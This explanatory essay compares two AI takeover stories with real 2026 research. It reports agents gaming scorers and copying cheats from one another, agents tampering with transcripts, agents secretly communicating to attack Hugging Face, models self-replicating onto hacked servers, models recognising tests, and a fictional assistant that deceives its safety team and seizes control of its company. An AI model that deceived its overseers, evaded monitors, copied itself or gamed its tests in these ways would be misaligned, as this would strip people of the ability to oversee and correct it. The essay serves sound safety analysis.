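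Hacking skills matter most for this story. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months. So if a leading lab's released model is good enough to sustain the story's ecosystem, an open-weight model will probably be good enough within a year. Defenders could use the better closed models in the meantime, an advantage that gets little attention in the story.

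### Open-source agents in practice

Open-source agents did become popular. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a language model lasting memory, tools, a schedule and access to messaging services. They report that Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. An OpenClaw agent can edit the files that contain its instructions, which makes it similar to the story's self-modifying agent.

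In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers saw agents obey strangers, disclose private information, use up resources without limit and pass unsafe practices to one another. These failures did not require the agents to be hostile. In one case, someone other than an agent's owner told it a secret. The agent could not delete a single email, so it protected the secret by resetting its own email account, with that person's approval, and lost access to its mail.

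Unlike the agents in the story, these agents rarely worked on their own, although OpenClaw woke them every 30 minutes so that they could continue with their tasks. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice and were looking for weaknesses, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

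The story's open-source network is also more clearly separate from the big labs than the real one is. OpenClaw is an open framework, but the model it runs on may be closed, as it was for two of these six agents. The company behind a closed model can cut such agents off, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Improvement by script

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a close real counterpart to the self-improving agent. Zhang and colleagues began with one simple coding agent built on a fixed language model. In each round, an agent studied the record of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The researchers tested the new version and kept it in an archive if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2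 to 30.7 per cent on a second test, Polyglot.

Later gains were sometimes smaller. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) had agents rewrite their scripts with a limited number of test runs. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its Polyglot score from 57.4 to 65.2 per cent. The two experiments used different models, methods and budgets, so the figures don't show that the gains from rewriting scripts are shrinking. In both experiments, the researchers chose what to test and which versions to keep, and the agents couldn't change that procedure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that improved scripts also worked with other language models and on other tests. That makes the story's escaped agents more plausible, since they have to move between whatever models they can reach.

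An agent that improves itself to raise a score may also learn to cheat. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes agents that improve a proxy measure of their code's quality without improving the code, and sometimes make it worse. This is a problem for the plot, because an agent whose only goal is a higher benchmark score could falsify its results instead of conquering the internet. But falsifying results can also do harm, as an incident in July 2026 showed.

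### Can agents copy themselves?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as setting up a complete working copy, including the model's weights. The first copies in the story would not count, because they are only scripts that call models on other people's servers. They are small and easy to move, but they stop working if the models' owners block their access. The copies become independent only when the agents start copying whole models as well.

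Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested this harder version in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its agent software onto it, and get the copy running. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The Claude models copied a Qwen model's weights because they had no access to their own. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The four machines were on three continents, and a person gave only one instruction, at the start.

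The servers were easy targets because each had one planted weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agents where to look. A copy also needs a machine with powerful graphics chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Hintze argues that the secret spread of a large model would be easy to detect because of its size, but this may be too optimistic, since the companies that own suitable machines often move large models every day. A copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a figure of 10 days for a typical company to notice an intrusion.

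These tests measured whether agents could copy themselves when told to. The evidence on whether they would do it unprompted is mixed. Air and colleagues cite AISI, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although success rates on the relevant skills rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. That result is closer to the story, in which the agent copies itself to get a job done. People could also start the spread on purpose, as the story's developers feared. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents than about agents getting out of control.

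### Cheating by example

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that don't copy themselves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. The honest options were to submit correct code and fail that test, or to report the fault. Agents cheated if they wrote code to pass the test anyway, which the instructions forbade. In the main experiments, agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. After they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

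Vaid also connected 256 agents in a network, planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Across 12 such networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, cutting the rate in the networks from 30 to 12 per cent after three rounds.

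In "Agentic Mess", clean-up fails because the survivors multiply. Vaid's results suggest it could also fail because deleting an agent does not remove the example it set for others. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. A network of several kinds of model might therefore be harder to corrupt than one that relied on a single susceptible model.

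### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

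The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already knew how to produce the answers but thought the scorer would also check how they got them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores. As in the story, the pursuit of an ordinary test score led to a serious intrusion. But the story's agent mistakes a rule for a bug, while many of these agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

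OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes other similarities. Agents divided up the work, adopted goals from one another and sometimes got in each other's way. OpenAI had rebuilt the software store in early July after an outage, and the rebuild happened to erase an earlier message board. Within days, the agents had found another way to communicate and created a new one. Neither account attributes this to natural selection.

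The agents came from a leading lab, not the open-source community. METR estimates that about 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its anti-hacking filters switched off for the tests. The crowd also formed differently, because OpenAI itself had launched tens of thousands of agents for the evaluation. People could still intervene. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, after a security alert.

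METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

The incident supports Kokotajlo's view that the most capable agents would be in the big labs, and it suggests that dangerous behaviour may appear there first. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. AISI and Epoch AI measured a lag of several months between closed and open-weight models, but this may understate how long open-weight models will take to catch up, because it only covers closed models that companies have already released. Once an open-weight model has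 these abilities, no single company will be able to stop every copy of it the way OpenAI could stop its own evaluation runs.

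## "A Friendly Face": an assistant that takes over its company

The team's second story, *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), is set in 2026 inside a leading AI company, where Kokotajlo had expected the most capable systems to be. The fictional company, MegaAI, has trained a model that beats the average human on every accepted test of intelligence, and turns it into an assistant called Friendlyface. The assistant can make long-term plans, but it asks users for confirmation before doing anything for them, such as booking a flight.

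### From a clean test to a powerless board

In training, three AI judges assess each decision. One predicts whether a court would find it lawful, another whether a doctor or psychologist would find it healthy for the user, and the third whether the user would be glad of it in hindsight. Testers love the result. The safety team can't provoke any harmful behaviour, but finds that Friendlyface knows it is being tested before release. A model with a hidden goal would then behave just as well, so the team refuses to call it safe.

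Rumours of a rival assistant and the success of a free open-source one make the managers impatient. They give the safety team four more weeks. If the team proves that Friendlyface is deceptive, the company will cancel the launch. Otherwise, it will release the assistant to a limited group. The team finds nothing conclusive. Its leader resigns and warns the public, with no practical effect.

The rival's assistant, Helpinghand, fails, and MegaAI becomes the most valuable company in history. It builds data centres, buys smaller companies and keeps refining the model on the model's own advice. Then things start to go wrong for critics. A competitor accuses Friendlyface of hacking it but can't prove it. A magazine investigates, and soon there is a report that one of its journalists took a bribe. The new head of the safety team asks the board for an emergency meeting but gets a meeting with only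 two managers. He loses his job the next day over documents that suggest he colluded with competitors. Each event has a possible innocent explanation, so the managers never face evidence that forces them to act.

A year after the launch, the board members are figureheads. MegaAI has far more computing power than its services need and is still adding more, and its managers don't know why. Friendlyface controls people's devices and bank accounts, and it can have stubborn opponents fired, jailed or killed. The story ends shortly before the AI decides that humanity no longer serves a purpose.

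### The goal in training and the goal the model learned

At the emergency meeting, the safety team explains its worry with terms from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The *base objective* is what the developers reward in training, here presumably the judges' approval. The *mesa-objective* is the goal the trained model pursues. Training adjusts a model until its behaviour scores well, but it doesn't directly give the model the base objective, so the two objectives can differ.

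The goal a model learns may differ from the intended one because the training situations were too unlike the real world. This happened to the AI player that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, and the problem became visible as soon as the coin moved. Deceptive alignment is harder to notice. It requires a model to have a goal that extends beyond training, understand that the developers would change this goal if they saw it, and expect a later chance to act on it. Such a model behaves well during training because doing so serves its hidden goal. The chief compliance officer compares this to a teenage daughter who behaves nicely only while her parent watches.

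The plot needs less deception than this explanation suggests. The judges assess one decision at a time, and none assesses the combined effect of millions of decisions. Writing a manager's emails is lawful, healthy and welcome, and so is recommending another data centre. A model that honestly pursued the judges' approval could therefore make a whole company depend on it. Deception becomes necessary once Friendlyface turns to crime, which the legal judge would have marked down in training.

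### What four weeks of testing can show

Some invented numbers show how little a clean test may mean. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models like Friendlyface are deceptive. A deceptive model passes the tests 95 per cent of the time, and an honest one always passes. Then 995 models pass, 95 of which are deceptive:

P(deceptive | pass) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) ≈ 0.095

Passing the test has lowered the chance of deception from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Ten independent tests of the same quality would lower it to 6.2 per cent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so the real gain would be smaller. A single test that caught 95 per cent of deceptive models would lower the chance to about 0.6 per cent. The value of a pass depends on how likely a deceptive model is to fail, which nobody at MegaAI knows.

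In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind making a similar point about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failure to do so "tells us little".

MegaAI launches a model unless the safety team proves it is deceptive, so in the example it would launch 95 of the 100 deceptive models. If it instead launched only when tests had brought the chance of deception below 1 per cent, the tests would have to catch at least 91 of the 100 deceptive models. Until they did, the company would also have to hold back the 900 honest ones. "Paths to failure" accepts this delay to honest models when it asks for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

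The managers argue that users would otherwise turn to less thoroughly tested assistants. This is a reasonable argument if the concern is bad advice, but it doesn't work for takeover, because Helpinghand makes too many mistakes to take over anything. If MegaAI had waited, it would have lost customers but reduced the danger its safety team was worried about, at least until a rival caught up.

The managers also set the deadline and the standard of proof, and they profit from the launch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams. MegaAI would have found outsiders like these harder to fire, but someone would still have to decide what to do if they found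 nothing.

### How managers become figureheads

The managers discuss their position at a mountain retreat where they have banned electronic devices. The chief financial officer admits to sending emails that Friendlyface wrote, sometimes without knowing the recipient. The chief executive replies that the company is worth more than its next three competitors combined.

The takeover starts with the assistant giving advice that is better than the managers' own judgement. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 recommendations are bad. A manager who checks all of them catches 5 bad ones but rejects 20 good ones. If every mistake is equally harmful, the company does better when the manager approves everything, so managers can get into the habit of approving everything without being lazy or manipulated.

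Managers who stop deciding also lose practice. After a year, the same manager might catch only 2 bad recommendations and reject 40 good ones, which makes checking look even less worthwhile. The company also comes to rely on things that only Friendlyface understands, such as the factories it designs. The board could still legally refuse Friendlyface's advice, but it no longer knows how to run the company without it. The CFO quits to look for a job that involves real decisions and stays unemployed.

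The chief technology officer reasonably objects that people depend on all their most useful technology. Eight billion people could not live without electricity and modern industry. But the electricity grid doesn't influence what people use the power for, whereas an assistant like Friendlyface affects their decisions, including whether to keep using it.

The weakest part of this account is how completely everyone gives in within a year. Managers could keep their skills by making some decisions without the assistant, or check its advice against a rival's model. The story rules out the second option by having MegaAI outclass and then absorb its competitors, whereas several companies had models of similar ability in late 2026. Courts and regulators also fail one after another. Von Wendt and colleagues acknowledge that they drastically simplified the decisions inside and outside MegaAI, but they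 doubt that a more realistic process would necessarily end differently.

### What readers thought was missing

Kokotajlo found this story more realistic than "Agentic Mess". He thought most people underrated the probability of a soft takeover by persuasion. His main criticism was that the story neglected hacking and AI-driven research. He wrote that by the time MegaAI builds factories that people don't understand, Friendlyface would presumably be doing basically all of the research and be far smarter than at the beginning.

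The team responded by adding a few lines to the conversation at the retreat. The CFO now seems to make Kokotajlo's point by saying that earlier versions of Friendlyface developed parts of the current one. Anthropic's figures on its own automated research have since supported this point.

Another reader expected alignment research to keep up. People would grow more suspicious as models became more powerful, and they would only have to align a model slightly smarter than themselves, which could then align its successor. In the reader's example, each generation is 50 per cent more capable than the last and its values drift by 0.1 per cent. After 32 generations, capability has grown about 430,000-fold and values have drifted by only 3 or 4 per cent.

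The example depends heavily on the size of the drift. If each generation lost 2 per cent of the values it inherited, nearly half of the original values would be gone after 32 generations. The example also depends on the first model being aligned, which MegaAI has no way to check. A deceptive Friendlyface could pass its own goal on to its successors while reporting that the drift was small. Von Wendt thought it unclear whether alignment would keep pace, since more capable models are harder to interpret but can also help with the research.

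### Would the AI need the Earth?

One reader complained that the story never reveals Friendlyface's goal, which made it impossible to tell whether the outcome was bad. Another thought that the AI's resistance to correction mattered more than its goal, but did not see why people would die out. Leaving out the goal fits the plot, because the characters don't know it either. But it also means that the story doesn't explain what would cause the extinction that von Wendt and colleagues say they expect.

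Von Wendt had offered a cause in an earlier post, *Prediction*. It builds on the idea of instrumental goals, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will* as a thesis about intelligent agents in general. Von Wendt imagines an AI that wants to make as many squiggles (worthless little objects) as possible. It would do better to become more intelligent first, which takes computing power, because it could then invent better technology and defeat any rivals, perhaps even in space. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal without a deadline, so von Wendt concludes that an uncontrollable AI would turn the Earth into a giant computer, and that the heat and lack of room would kill all life. The team had not discussed this argument thoroughly, so the story only hints at it with its unexplained data centres.

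Readers of both posts doubted that the Earth was a good place for this. A solid sphere has the smallest surface for its volume, so it is the worst shape for getting rid of heat. Computers orbiting the Sun would have plenty of energy and could use material from the asteroids. Von Wendt answered that he had meant only the Earth's surface, and that covering it would be a step toward something larger.

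Another objection was that the AI might prefer results now to results later. An AI that values each year's output 5 per cent less than the previous year's should wait 100 years only if doing so increases the output more than about 170-fold. Von Wendt conceded that his argument may fail in some such cases, but pointed out that turning the visible universe into squiggles, rather than just the Earth, would increase the output by a far larger factor.

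One reader of "A Friendly Face" argued that the Earth holds such a tiny share of the available resources that an AI would lose little by sparing it. This is true, but an AI that doesn't care about people at all has no reason to accept even a small loss. It would also begin on Earth, where the factories and power stations are. Better sites in space would give it a reason to expand, but not much reason to leave the Earth alone in the meantime. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice.

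The dispute therefore depends on whether the AI would care about people at least a little. Friendlyface learned its goal from judges who rewarded lawful, healthy and welcome advice, so its goal might well involve people. It might, for example, want contented users. People could then survive without ever regaining control, which would still be an existential catastrophe if they lost most of their prospects. Extinction requires a goal almost entirely unconnected to human welfare, and the story gives no reason to expect training to produce one.

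### Models that recognise tests

Real models in 2026 can also recognise tests, though less reliably than Friendlyface. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among its company's tested models.

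This measures what models can do when asked, but some also consider whether they are being tested without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signs of test recognition changed its safety-related behaviour. Test recognition can therefore affect the results of safety tests, as MegaAI's safety team feared.

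A score of 0.89 still means a wrong ranking in about one pair out of nine, so a model that misbehaved whenever it thought nobody was testing it would soon get caught. Friendlyface avoids this by behaving well everywhere until it has enough power, so no behavioural test before release could expose it.

Real models have been much less patient than the assistant in this story. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have hacked real systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also researched how to edit their own transcripts. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR found small-scale tampering in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. These cases are evidence of deception for short-term aims, such as a better score, but they don't show that any model is hiding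 a long-term goal.

### Reading the model instead

Interpretability is now more advanced than in the story, where researchers can link single neurons to words like "sports" but can't follow more abstract thoughts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description. They found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so they checked their findings with other methods. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the company Goodfire reports finding an internal signal that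 accompanies cheating and building detectors for it.

These tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

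An unreliable tool could still have helped MegaAI. Suppose a tool catches half of the deceptive models, including half of those that pass the other tests, and wrongly flags a tenth of the honest ones. A model that passes both the tool and the other tests has about a 5.5 per cent chance of being deceptive, down from 9.5 per cent with the other tests alone. Among all 1,000 models, the tool flags 50 deceptive and 90 honest ones, so a flagged model has a 36 per cent chance of being deceptive. Most people would want to delay a launch on that evidence, but it isn't proof, and MegaAI's rule would allow the launch.

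### Influence without a plan

Friendlyface steers people through advice that each of them finds helpful. Weaker steering may happen without any hidden plan. *Value Leakage* (2026) is about how a language model's answers are, in the words of its subtitle, "silently shaped by its own values". If an assistant shifted 1 per cent of 100 million decisions in the same direction, it would change a million of them, and no single user could tell.

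An auditor could ask the assistant to choose between two equivalent products 10,000 times. If it picked one of them 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, the difference would be about twice the typical random error and worth investigating. The retailers who sue MegaAI over biased recommendations need evidence of this kind. The method works less well on an assistant that recognises audits and behaves differently during them.

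Small biases amount to much less than control, however. Friendlyface talks millions of people out of fringe beliefs and discourages nearly all of its opponents in advance, which takes far more persuasive power than slightly biasing its answers. Its users' dependence makes this easier, since they have let it into their work and private lives and have few good alternatives.

### A less competent MegaAI

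MegaAI is a fairly careful company. It has the largest safety team in the industry, uses every known safety technique and complies with consumer protection law. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that most takeover stories assume too much competence of this kind. They focus on whether a very intelligent AI could beat a reasonably competent civilisation, and neglect the possibility that a moderately intelligent one could do catastrophic harm in a civilisation that responds badly.

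In one of the essay's embarrassing examples, a bug at OpenAI reversed the reward signal in training, so a model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. In another, a director of alignment at Meta connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting messages.

If MegaAI were less competent, the story would not need a model that can fool the safety team. The team could find clear signs of deception, and the managers could launch anyway because a delay would be expensive. Friendlyface would not have to manipulate many people either, since, according to the essay, some people would help a misaligned AI openly, for profit or out of conviction. This version requires less of the AI and fits the visible misbehaviour of 2026 better than the story's perfect test results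 do.

A commenter pointed out that a weaker AI would probably have trouble killing everyone, and that its disasters might wreck chip factories and research labs while people survived. Another hoped for a near miss with severe damage, which might frighten organisations into being more careful. Friendlyface gives MegaAI no such warning, because the assistant makes no serious mistake that anyone can prove.
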